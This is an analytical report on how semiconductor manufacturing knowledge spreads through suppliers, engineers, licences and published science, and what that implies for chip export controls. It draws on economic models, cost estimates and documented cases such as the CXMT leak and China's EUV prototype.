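A share α of chip buyers buy from whichever chipmaker offers the better deal. The remaining buyers are loyal, half to A and half to B, and pay whatever the chip is worth to them. A's chip is worth λ. B's chip is also worth λ if B has both the tool and the secret, but only λ₀ if it has the tool alone. Without the tool, B's chip loses a fraction γ of its value, so γ measures how much B depends on the supplier.

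A and S choose the contract that gives them the highest combined profit:

Exclusivity: (1 − α)λ/2 + α[λ − (1 − γ)λ₀]

Confidentiality only: (1 − α)λ/2 + α(λ − λ₀) + (1 − α)γλ₀/2

Neither: (1 − α)λ/2 + (1 − α)γλ/2

The first term in each line is A's income from loyal buyers. The terms beginning with α are its income from buyers who would switch. In the last line, A and B sell equally good chips, so price competition between them eliminates that income. The terms containing (1 − α)γ are the supplier's sales to B.

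Suppose λ is 100, λ₀ is 80 and γ is 0.5. The combined profits are then:

| Buyers who would switch | Exclusivity | Confidentiality only | Neither | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 51 | 65 | 67.5 | Neither |
| 30 percent | 53 | 55 | 52.5 | Confidentiality |
| 50 percent | 55 | 45 | 37.5 | Exclusivity |

When few buyers would switch between A and B, A loses little by helping B, and the supplier S earns more by selling B a better tool, so the secret spreads. When competition is stronger, A and S still want B to buy the tool but keep the secret to themselves. When it is stronger still, they shut B out completely.

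Exclusivity is always the best choice when α, the share of buyers who would switch, is above one-third. The secret spreads when α is below γ/(γ + 2), where γ is how much B depends on the supplier. The limit is stricter if the secret would more than double the value of B's chip. If B can almost do without the supplier (γ = 0.2), the secret spreads only when α is below about 9 percent. If B can't make the chip without the supplier, the limit rises to 33 percent. A supplier that is hard to replace therefore has the strongest incentive to pass on what its customers teach it, because it can raise its own price to capture the benefit.

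This would give governments a reason to expect chokepoints to be knowledge hubs too, but the model has two weaknesses. If B rather than S set the price of the tool, A and S would always choose exclusivity. The game also lasts only one round, so a supplier that reveals a customer's secret never loses that customer's later business. In the 2024 revision, Fadeev replaced this model with one in which a firm patents half of a technology and keeps the other half secret. Partners then need a licence to use the secret, and rivals can't improve on the patent without knowing the secret.

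Fadeev tested that explanation on litigated patents. Citations to patents whose owners had also sued over trade secrets were about 9 percent more concentrated in one firm than citations to other litigated patents. This fits the explanation, though firms don't choose at random which secrets to sue over.

### How TSMC learned to use copper

The 2022 model came with a case from the chip industry, based on a history by Kwanghui Lim. In the 1990s chipmakers were learning to use copper to wire chips. IBM worked with Novellus, which developed a tool for depositing the copper. Their contract barred Novellus from revealing the partnership and, at first, from selling the tool to a list of other companies. Motorola was more open with its suppliers, which included Applied Materials. TSMC started later than IBM and Motorola and relied mainly on equipment suppliers for technical knowledge, working closely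 with Applied Materials.

Citations to two leading copper patents show the same contrast. IBM's suppliers made 94 percent of the citations to a patent that IBM shared with Novellus. Motorola's suppliers made 23 percent of the citations to its patent, and other firms that shared a supplier with Motorola made 39 percent. TSMC alone made 5 percent.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Novellus part-owned the IBM patent and made 64 percent of the citations to it. IBM's other suppliers still made about five-sixths of the remaining citations. Those suppliers include Lam Research and Applied Materials, which also sell deposition tools, so IBM's restrictions did not stop other toolmakers from working on related inventions.

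The copper case is the most direct evidence here that a toolmaker can carry knowledge between competing chipmakers. But it is only one case, and Motorola chose to be open. A toolmaker whose customers all insisted on secrecy might pass on much less, even with as many supply links.

The model also applies to two kinds of export control. A ban on selling the tool to B has the same effect as exclusivity, and a know-how restriction has the same effect as confidentiality. With the numbers above, the know-how restriction reduces the value of B's chip from 100 to 80, and the ban on the tool reduces it to 40. If B already knows the secret, the know-how restriction has no effect, while the ban on the tool reduces the chip's value to 50. The secret is then worth only 10 to B, instead of 20 with the tool. Cutting off equipment can therefore lower the value of knowledge that a target already has, by an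 amount that depends on how closely the knowledge is tied to that equipment.

### Who learns from whom

Before a government restricts suppliers or their customers, it needs to know which learns from the other. The evidence is mixed. *The Strength of Long Ties and the Weakness of Strong Ties* (Todo, Matous and Inoue, 2015) cites research on American high-tech firms that found more innovative customers made their suppliers more innovative. The effect was stronger in longer relationships, but it did not depend significantly on how similar the two firms' technologies were. Fadeev also estimates that suppliers cite their customers slightly more than customers cite their suppliers.

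Benz, Larch and Zimmer (2014), in *Trade in Ideas*, matched patents to company records and found the opposite, with stronger spillovers from component makers to their users than in the other direction. The studies use different firms and measures, so neither result establishes which direction is stronger for chips. The finding about long relationships is more useful for assessing export controls. If learning builds up over years, ending a long relationship prevents more future learning than ending a new one, but knowledge has also had more time to pass between the companies.

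Todo and colleagues studied the supply networks of about 36,800 Japanese manufacturers, using data from 2006 and 2012. Firms with more suppliers and customers in other regions applied for more patents. Firms whose partners traded heavily with one another applied for fewer and were less productive, probably because partners who all know each other tend to know the same things.

That finding is evidence against using the number of links to identify knowledge hubs. The leading chip firms share many suppliers and customers, so a firm may learn less from a tenth link inside this group than from one link outside it. However, the sample contained only firms with a single site, and "distant" meant a different Japanese prefecture. TSMC's relationship with ASML is very different from the relationships these firms typically have.

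*Strong ties and weak ties of the knowledge spillover network* (Wang, Sung and colleagues, 2017) compared joint research between chip companies (a strong tie) with patent citations (a weak tie) in three periods defined by silicon wafer size. It found that knowledge spread more efficiently through citations than through joint research. Joint research was more useful for identifying technologies that firms had in common, while citations were more useful for identifying specialised ones.

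Fadeev's results complicate the distinction, because if most citations come from business partners, a citation between two chip firms may reflect years of close cooperation. The ties that Wang and colleagues call weak may be strong commercial relationships without formal joint research.

The central firms in these networks also differ from those in the supply maps. For the 12-inch wafer period (1997 to 2011), Wang and colleagues list Samsung, Toshiba, NEC and STMicroelectronics as highly central in both joint research and citations. TSMC and ASML are not on the list, although TSMC ranks first by betweenness in recent maps of supply links. The periods and the ways of choosing firms differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the most central supplier is also the most central source of knowledge.

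### Knowledge that crosses borders without trade

Company records can show sources of knowledge that trade statistics miss. In the copper case, Taiwan's imports of American tools would correctly point to the United States as a source, but not to Motorola, which taught the toolmaker, Applied Materials. The import figures would also look the same if Applied Materials had kept what it learned from Motorola secret.

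More trade can also reduce sharing, because imports bring competition. Fadeev found that citation concentration rose more between 1991 and 2007 in technologies more exposed to imports from China. When import exposure rose by one percentage point more, concentration rose by about 1.8 percent more. As a check, Fadeev ran the same test on patents held by universities and government agencies, which don't compete with imports. The estimate was 1.7, almost the same as for companies, but it was much less precise and so not statistically significant. The check therefore does little to rule out another cause that affected both groups.

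Knowledge can spread through published science without a supply link. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, studied 6.7 million Chinese invention patents. They translated the titles and summaries into English, picked out scientific phrases and searched for the same phrases in earlier papers. They then credited each country according to its share of the matching papers.

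In 2000, American papers accounted for 32 percent of the matches and Chinese papers for 1 percent. By 2025 the American share had fallen to 17 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 26 percent. China overtook the United States in 2021, before the main chip controls of October 2022. By 2025 China was also ahead in semiconductors and artificial intelligence, while the United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing, quantum technology and biotechnology.

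A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read a particular paper. As China publishes more papers, its share of the matches will rise even if Chinese inventors keep reading the same American work. Chen and Esposito partly address this by identifying the country where each phrase first appeared. In 2025, of the phrases that were more than ten years old when a patent used them, 41 percent came from the United States and 3 percent from China. Of the newer phrases, 46 percent came from China and 12 percent from the United States.

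Chinese inventors thus still build on a large stock of older American ideas, which export controls cannot take back. For newer ideas, the United States has much less to withhold. Chen and Esposito conclude that restrictions on American science are losing their effect. That conclusion does not extend to chipmaking equipment or process skill, because people who learn from a paper how a transistor works still have to build a factory that makes billions of them with few defects.

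Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, followed knowledge in the other direction, starting with about 360,000 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation and finding the shortest chain of citations from each paper to a patent. A typical chain had three steps and took about eight years. American researchers wrote 83 percent of the starting papers, and American inventors held 62 percent of the patents at the end, but researchers abroad wrote 56 percent of the papers in between. In chains that ended in an American patent, that foreign share was about 45 percent.

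Esposito then simulated barriers by deleting citations that crossed the US border. Deleting half of them reduced the number of chains ending in American patents by 11 percent and the number ending in foreign patents by 7 percent. Deleting all of them reduced those numbers by 16 and 64 percent, respectively. In a separate simulation of research that had not yet led to a patent, a complete barrier reduced Intel's expected chains by 36 percent and Micron's by 64 percent.

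The simulation uses a citation network and doesn't account for scientists looking for other ways to get the same knowledge. The sample also starts with American-funded research, so it can't show how much foreign research that began elsewhere contributes to American patents. Even so, the results suggest that partial barriers to science could hurt American inventors more than foreign ones. The current chip rules avoid much of this risk because they exempt published information and fundamental research. The same exemptions leave Chinese firms free to learn from foreign papers, whatever happens to their suppliers.

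### TSMC, ASML and Nvidia

The copper history shows that TSMC took in knowledge from equipment suppliers, but not that it passes knowledge to its own customers. Nvidia and AMD both buy from TSMC, and Fadeev's general finding implies that firms sharing a supplier that large should cite each other more often. None of these studies tested whether TSMC's customers do.

The pattern may not apply fully, because a foundry that passed Nvidia's designs to AMD would risk losing both as customers. Fadeev's one-round model leaves out this risk. TSMC can instead use what it learns from making one customer's chip to improve its own process, which gives all its customers better chips without teaching them how TSMC made the improvement. If so, a Chinese designer barred from TSMC loses access to better chips, but little knowledge that it could have used in a factory of its own.

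Nvidia is TSMC's customer, so the relevant findings are those on innovative buyers. They suggest that TSMC and the memory makers may learn a good deal about packaging and fast memory by meeting Nvidia's demands. This is an inference from other high-tech firms, and the knowledge would move up the supply chain, to Taiwan and South Korea. None of these studies measured what the buyers of Nvidia's accelerators learn. A ban on sales to those buyers would reduce their computing power, but these studies give no evidence that it would remove an important source of knowledge about making chips.

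The case for knowledge spreading through a shared supplier seems strongest for ASML, though no study here traced knowledge through it. Like Applied Materials in the copper case, ASML sells to competing chipmakers and works with them on difficult equipment. Its customers have no alternative for EUV scanners, which in Fadeev's model gives ASML more reason to share what it learns. Records of supply links are poorly suited to tracing this knowledge, because American rules require a listed company to name only customers that provide more than 10 percent of its sales, and coverage of foreign firms is limited. A direct test would compare how often chipmakers cited each other's lithography patents before and after they began using the same ASML scanner, with chipmakers that did not buy it as a control.

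## Cost estimates: how much chipmakers learn from production abroad

Patents record little of what a chipmaker knows about running a factory, but its costs should reflect that knowledge. Economists call the fall in costs that comes with production experience "learning by doing". In chipmaking, this mostly means better yields. As much as 90 percent of a new memory chip's early output may be faulty, but that share can later fall below 10 percent because engineers use each production run to find out what went wrong in the last one. If costs in one country also fall when factories elsewhere gain experience, knowledge is probably crossing borders, and export controls might slow that flow.

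The usual measure of learning is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, a chip that costs $100 to make after the first million units costs $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, made the first systematic test of whether this learning spreads between chipmakers. They used quarterly shipments from 32 makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, for seven generations of the chip. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share, using a model in which firms with larger shares charge larger markups. At the demand elasticity they assumed, a firm with 18 percent of the market has costs equal to 90 percent of the price.

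They then measured each firm's experience as

E = own output + a × output of other firms in its country + b × output of firms abroad

If a and b are zero, a firm learns only from its own production. If both are one, it learns as much from a rival's chip as from its own.

The learning rate averaged 20 percent, a averaged 0.28 and b averaged 0.32. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from a chip it made as from a chip another firm made, and whether the other firm was at home or abroad made no clear difference. The rest of the world had usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so other firms' total output added more to a firm's experience than its own did.

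These spillover figures come from a simplified version of the model. The full version gave similar learning rates, but in six of eight cases its spillover estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Experience also grows with time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that steadily lowers costs. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the learning rate for one-megabit chips fell from 18 percent to 1 percent, although the average across generations barely changed.

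Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip, EPROM, and also found significant spillovers, with little difference between domestic and foreign sources. Gruber found that experience commonly carries over to the next generation of chips, while Irwin and Klenow found this in only two of seven generations. If experience does not carry over, a chipmaker that loses its foreign contacts starts almost from scratch with each new generation, which arrived every three to five years in this period. If it does, what the chipmaker learned before the break stays useful for much longer.

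### Wafer prices, 2004 to 2019

By the 2000s many chip designers were "fabless", meaning they owned no factories and bought finished wafers from foundries. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) applies Irwin and Klenow's approach to the foundry business. It uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body. The survey asks fabless firms what they paid for wafers, how many they bought and which country the foundry was in, and it covers about a fifth of the wafers they buy.

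They inferred costs from prices, allowing for the fact that a foundry may sell cheaply at first to gain experience. Their cost formula is

cost = other factors × H^γ

The other factors include wages, the complexity of the chip, and constants for each country, technology and quarter. H is the foundry's experience with one technology, meaning a combination of wafer size and line width:

H = 1 + Y_own + α × (Y_firm − Y_own) + μ × (Y_world − Y_own)

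Y_own is the number of wafers the foundry has made with that technology. Y_firm is the number it has made with all technologies, so α is how much a wafer made with a different technology adds to experience, relative to one made with the same technology. Y_world is the number everyone has made with that technology, so μ is the relative contribution of a wafer made abroad. The exponent γ sets how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of H multiplies the cost by 2^γ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^γ.

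The table shows the estimates as Goldberg and colleagues added each source of learning, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sources of learning included | γ | α | μ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output, same technology | −0.066 (0.007) | – | – | 4.5% |
| Plus the foundry's other technologies | −0.191 (0.050) | 0.174 (0.075) | – | 12.4% |
| Plus output abroad | −0.364 (0.054) | 0.179 (0.063) | 0.138 (0.058) | 22.3% |

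A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad with the same technology. But foreign output is often more than seven times as large as the foundry's own, so Goldberg and colleagues, like Irwin and Klenow, conclude that foreign output probably adds more to the foundry's learning overall.

### What losing the link would cost

Suppose a foundry has made 100 wafers with some technology and foundries abroad have made 1,000. Let μ be 0.1, and set α to zero to ignore the foundry's other technologies. The foundry's experience is 1 + 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 201 if it learns from production abroad and 101 if it doesn't. With γ at −0.364, learning from production abroad makes its wafers about 22 percent cheaper, so losing that learning would make them about 28 percent more expensive.

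With the estimated μ of 0.138, the link lowers costs by 27 percent. The 95 percent range for μ runs from about 0.02 to 0.25, which would put the saving between 8 and 37 percent. The link saves less if the foundry also has experience with other technologies. If the same foundry has also made 1,000 wafers of other kinds and α is 0.179, the saving falls to 14 percent.

The example compares a foundry that always had the link with one that never did, but an export control breaks the link partway through, and the foundry keeps what it has already learned. Suppose its experience has reached 201 when the link breaks, and cumulative output at home and abroad then doubles. Its experience will be 301 instead of 401, and its costs will be 11 percent higher than if the link had lasted. That is less than half the 28 percent penalty for a foundry that never had the link.

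A control does more damage if it takes effect before the foundry starts on a new technology, but the formula is least reliable in that case. A foundry about to make its first wafer has experience of 101 with the link and 1 without it, which implies that the link lowers its costs by 81 percent. Counting wafers in thousands changes these figures to 1.1 and 1, and the saving shrinks to 3 percent. The estimated effect on new technologies, the main target of export controls, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

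### Evidence from late entrants

The estimate of μ rests mostly on the prices that foundries charged when they first offered a technology. Foundries in Taiwan and Japan introduced 90-nanometre chips at high prices, which fell quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at much lower prices, which fell slowly. If every foundry learned only from its own output, the slow decline in Chinese prices would mean that experience hardly mattered, which is why the first row of the table shows a learning rate of only 4.5 percent. If Chinese foundries had already learned from the leaders, their prices should start low and fall slowly, as they did. Prices from other late entrants follow the same pattern for chips of 50 to 89 nanometres.

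Low first prices could have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over time, but they cannot rule out subsidies that governments pay only while a foundry is starting on a technology. Many governments would have had to pay such subsidies to produce the pattern, although government support for chipmaking has been heaviest in each country's early years. Poor quality seems a less likely explanation. From 2005 to 2008, all surveyed orders from China and 89 percent of those from Taiwan had yields above 75 percent. China was making mostly older chips that were easier to produce, so this does not mean its foundries were better.

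The results have also changed a great deal between versions of the study. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), which summarizes the first version, gave a learning rate of 3.4 percent, or 4.7 percent with learning across technologies, using data up to 2015. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2025), reported 44 percent, with γ at −0.83 and μ at 0.05. The February 2026 version halved the learning rate and nearly tripled μ. These two changes almost cancel out in the example above, where the link saves 28 percent with the 2025 estimates and 27 percent with the 2026 ones, but they would not if foreign output were 100 times the foundry's own.

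Even the main finding about foundries has changed. Goldberg wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that learning was more specific to a firm than to a chip generation, and that TSMC's advantage lay in carrying its expertise from one technology to another. In the 2026 estimates, a wafer made with another technology adds less than a fifth as much to learning as one made with the same technology.

Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, estimated learning without using wafer prices. The paper uses data on when individual foundries moved to each new generation of advanced chips between 2010 and 2023 to estimate how low followers' research costs must be to explain how often they caught up. In the main estimate, a follower pays 22 percent of what the leader would pay for the same research effort. The 95 percent range is 7 to 92 percent, and 100 percent would mean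 no spillover, so the data fit anything from a very large spillover to a very small one.

Miao also simulated a policy that stops foreign leaders from building plants in China and weakens spillovers to Chinese foundries. The policy can backfire if trade breaks down, because Chinese foundries then have their home market to themselves and earn more from catching up. The result depends on how much the policy reduces spillovers, and Miao's data measure that reduction poorly.

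### From wafer prices to export controls

The survey ends in 2019, before the controls of October 2022 and before foundries made any of today's leading AI accelerators. Goldberg and colleagues also left out memory chips, so the data cannot be used to estimate learning in high-bandwidth memory. The data also don't show what happened to a foundry after it lost access to foreign knowledge. The example's 22 percent is a prediction from foundries that kept their foreign links.

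The survey records a foundry's country but not its name, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as one supplier. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but it can misidentify the source of learning. Wafers from a Taiwanese-owned plant in China count as Chinese. If that plant starts with low costs because its parent sent engineers and process recipes, the model counts a transfer within one company as a spillover between countries. Export controls on sales to Chinese-owned foundries would not affect that transfer.

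The biggest difficulty is that μ includes better equipment. Goldberg and colleagues say it covers improvements in inputs such as lithography machines as well as transfers of technology. Suppose TSMC's orders pay for the development of a better scanner, and a Chinese foundry later buys the same model. The foundry's costs fall because others produced first, and the estimate counts this as learning even if the foundry's engineers learned nothing. It was also hard to separate better machines from better knowledge in the country regressions.

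The formula also cannot show whether well-connected suppliers teach more than others, because μ is the same for every foreign wafer. Taiwan made 56 percent of the surveyed wafers, Singapore 8 percent and China 10 percent. If the foundry in the example were Chinese and lost only what it learned from Taiwan, its costs would rise by about 14 percent. If it lost only what it learned from Singapore, they would rise by less than 2 percent. The difference comes entirely from how much each country produces. Ranking suppliers by output would also leave out ASML, which makes no wafers.

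A government that wants domestic chips can compensate a foundry for a 28 percent cost penalty. However, the cost curve is based on foundries already in production and does not cover a complete cut-off.

### Who might carry the knowledge

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that fabless designers and equipment suppliers carry much of the knowledge between foundries. A designer works closely with a foundry and its suppliers to decide how a chip will be made. Other designers adopt the same specifications because the foundry can then pool their orders and produce more cheaply. Once a process is standard, designers and suppliers can take it to foundries in other countries, along with what they learned from the first one. In their example, TSMC and ASML improve a production step together, and ASML then brings the improvement to other foundries it works with. The slides name the Chinese foundry SMIC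 as one that could benefit.

This is a hypothesis, and Goldberg and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish it from foreign investment, research partnerships, licensing or hiring engineers from abroad. The survey does not identify buyers or equipment suppliers, so researchers cannot use it to check whether foundries that shared a customer or toolmaker had more similar costs. Irwin and Klenow tested whether partners in joint ventures between DRAM makers learned more from each other than from other firms. They found no sign of this, although their estimates were imprecise. Patent citations, by contrast, are heavily concentrated among business partners.

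Goldberg and colleagues also stress that companies choose whether to share. When Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay to develop EUV lithography, ASML told investors that the results would be "available to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions". This was a commercial decision of the kind that the previous section's model of suppliers' secrets is meant to explain. Export controls later overrode it for Chinese customers.

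Sharing manufacturing knowledge takes work even when everyone involved wants to do it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields improve through deliberate effort, not simply with volume. Some of the knowledge is specific to the plant that developed a process and is lost when the process moves to another plant. A supplier that visits both plants may therefore pass on only part of the first plant's knowledge.

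Which policy would work depends on how a foundry learns. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026) separates written knowledge, individual skills and organisational routines, because each travels differently and governments can control some more easily than others. A ban on sales would hurt a foundry that gains mainly from better scanners, and limits on servicing would hurt one that depends on visiting engineers. If a foundry learns mainly by hiring experienced staff from abroad, restricting ASML's sales would not stop that learning. The estimate of μ combines all these channels.

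## Case histories of know-how moving with engineers, licences and service

Individual cases can show which channel knowledge moved through, because court files, interviews and news reports often name the people who carried it. In the best-documented cases, these were mainly engineers who trained abroad or changed employer. The source and recipient countries also traded the relevant goods in some of these cases and hardly did in others, but every recipient still had to get machines from somewhere.

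### A recipe with 620 steps

Making a memory chip involves etching narrow holes through a stack of thin films. If the machine stops too early, some film remains at the bottom of the holes and the circuit doesn't connect. If it runs too long, it etches into the layer below. The right gas mixture, pressure, power and time depend on the films that earlier steps left behind, and they change as parts of the machine wear out. A patent may describe the method and the manual explains the controls, but engineers have to find the settings that work in their own factory.

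Samsung's recipe for DRAM has 620 steps, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, a September 2026 Tom's Hardware report on a Korean court case. By Kremer's formula, if every step spoiled one chip in a hundred, only 0.2 percent of the chips would work. If every step spoiled one in a thousand, 54 percent would work. Real defects are less evenly spread, but small improvements at each step can clearly make the difference between a useless factory and a profitable one.

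TSMC's expansion into Arizona is a good test of how much a chip factory depends on skilled staff, because the company already owned the process recipes and could buy the same machines. In July 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, saying that it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to Arizona and brought many of its American engineers to Taiwan for training. Local building unions disputed the shortage and suspected TSMC of wanting cheaper labour, so the company's explanation may be incomplete. By January 2025 TSMC was reporting yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Trade statistics would include the machines shipped to Arizona but not the training by Taiwanese staff.

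### The licence that started Taiwan's industry

In 1976 the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese government laboratory, licensed chip technology from RCA, an American electronics company. ITRI's planners wanted to acquire full manufacturing ability rather than a finished plant, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). RCA taught ITRI a 7.5-micron process that was already old, since the most advanced computers needed a 3-micron process. ITRI used it mainly for watch chips.

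The RCA deal cost about $10 million, and Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* describes the training as its most important part. Engineers spent a year at RCA sites, studying chip design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment management in Florida. The first group had 19 members, according to the government magazine Taiwan Today. Some trainees were already living in the United States, as the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* notes, so Taiwan was also recruiting from its diaspora.

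Robert Tsao, who later ran the foundry UMC, was one of the trainees. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), he recalled spending two months learning how RCA planned production and logistics. He took the complete set of rules home, and UMC and other companies largely followed them. This knowledge of how to organise a factory would not have come with a machine or a patent.

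In this case the equipment and the know-how moved together because the contract linked them. RCA would guarantee yields only if ITRI bought the equipment that RCA used, but Taiwanese law required public bidding for large government purchases. Tsao got around the law by having a state purchasing agency in New York specify the brand, and the authorities investigated him for almost a year.

Within six months ITRI's demonstration plant had a yield of 70 percent, compared with 50 percent at RCA's own factories. Tsao credits the newer equipment and the quality of the engineers, several of whom had doctorates from Princeton. Training alone would probably have achieved less with ordinary engineers.

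The knowledge then spread inside Taiwan without further help from RCA. ITRI founded UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. TSMC received technology for more advanced chips from the Dutch company Philips. Tsao says it also received a second demonstration plant with 500 to 600 trained people, but he ran a rival firm and thought the government favoured TSMC, so his figures may not be neutral. He also says ITRI kept the first plant and competed with UMC, whereas Asterisk reports that ITRI gave the plant to UMC.

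ITRI aimed for 15 percent of its staff to leave each year, and about 85 percent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40 percent of managers at companies in Hsinchu's science park had worked at ITRI. ITRI fits the definition of a knowledge hub better than almost any company in this industry, because it took in technology from several foreign firms and passed it on to dozens of local ones. But it sold little, so a map of supply links would probably have placed it near the edge.

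RCA could have refused the licence in 1976, or a government could have forbidden it, but cutting off access to RCA after the engineers had gone home would have achieved very little.

### From TSMC to Samsung and SMIC

Foundries compete for the same customers and have little reason to teach one another, but engineers can move between them. The Taiwanese executive Richard Chang founded SMIC in China in 2000 and hired a team from TSMC, according to the business site Verdict. TSMC sued SMIC over trade secrets. TSMC (2004) said that a federal judge had sent the claims to the state courts without ruling on their merits. The companies eventually settled.

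The best-known individual case is Liang Mong-song, who spent 17 years at TSMC and became a senior research director. He left in 2009 and taught at a Korean university whose main backer is Samsung. His non-compete agreement expired in February 2011, and in July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung. TSMC sued him. According to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a note by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets, from giving Samsung information about its researchers and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

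This was the first time a Taiwanese court had stopped a former executive from working for a competitor after such an agreement had expired. But the final ruling came in August 2015, when Liang had been at Samsung for four years and the ban had about four months left. Patterson (2015) reports in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* that the leaked secrets included TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Under the know-how formula, the court had cut off new knowledge but left the existing stock in place.

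Liang joined SMIC in 2017. In a December 2020 letter, printed in translation in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that an average company would need more than ten. He was threatening to resign at the time, so he had reason to stress his own importance. But SMIC did later make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, which makes the core of his claim credible.

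Liang brought the know-how from Taiwan by way of Korea, but Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reports that the seven-nanometre work depended mostly on imported machines and materials. Some of the equipment came from the United States. When the United States blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, the company admitted that developing chips at 10 nanometres or below would be difficult, and an analyst estimated that its stockpiles would last three to six months.

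Caixin's article also gives a counterexample. Chiang Shang-yi, who had spent 16 years at TSMC and been its chief technology officer, left SMIC in 2019 to help set up Hongxin, a chipmaker in Wuhan with plans worth billions of dollars. Hongxin ran short of cash before it made any chips, and Chiang resigned in less than a year. Liang had joined a working company with machines and a large staff, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

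### Memory recipes from Korea

The Korean cases involve CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in June 2016. They are directly relevant to AI because HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. Prosecutors allege that CXMT's head of development, who had led DRAM development at Samsung, drew up a plan called Project Hefei in August 2016. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites leaked court documents, CXMT was to obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, complete its research by July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The company reportedly first tried to work from its staff's collective memory, and the plan to get the written recipe suggests that managers did not expect this to be enough.

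In December 2025 Heekyong Yang of Reuters reported that prosecutors had indicted ten people. The prosecutors said that one Samsung researcher, before leaving to join CXMT, had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, along with their order, equipment specifications and ways to improve yields. CXMT then adjusted the recipe to suit its own equipment and tested it. In 2023 it became the first Chinese company to make 10-nanometre-class DRAM. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing the process. Prosecutors say the process also helped CXMT's later work on HBM.

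Even the complete recipe therefore needed people who could adapt it. At a trial in 2026, a former Samsung engineer who had spent almost three decades at the company testified about CXMT's origins. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), the engineer said the leaks let CXMT skip years of research.

Courts have accepted much of the prosecutors' case. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* describes a seven-year sentence for Kim, a former manager. A Seoul court gave a former researcher seven years in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). The courts had less reason to measure how much time the leaks saved. The companies declined to comment, and some testimony comes from people who could gain by cooperating. An appeal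 court cut Kim's sentence to six years partly for that reason, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025).

South Korea and China trade chips in large quantities, but Samsung did not sell CXMT the machines or the recipe. Prosecutors say CXMT also obtained technology from SK Hynix through a supplier, and the court that sentenced Kim also sentenced an employee of a partner company. In Fadeev's model, a shared supplier likewise carries one chipmaker's secret to a rival, but here the carriers were breaking the law.

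### The Chinese EUV prototype

Lithography is the hardest test of whether know-how can cross a border without the equipment. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen nevertheless completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

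Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and the two people said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they had fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. A government recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

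The project also trains people who never worked for ASML. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed. In effect, the project is recording the skills of a few people in a form that others can learn from.

The team used parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and included restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The largest gap is in the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. Although Zeiss is a peripheral supplier by the network scores, its absence has held the project back more than that of ASML, whose former employees the team could hire.

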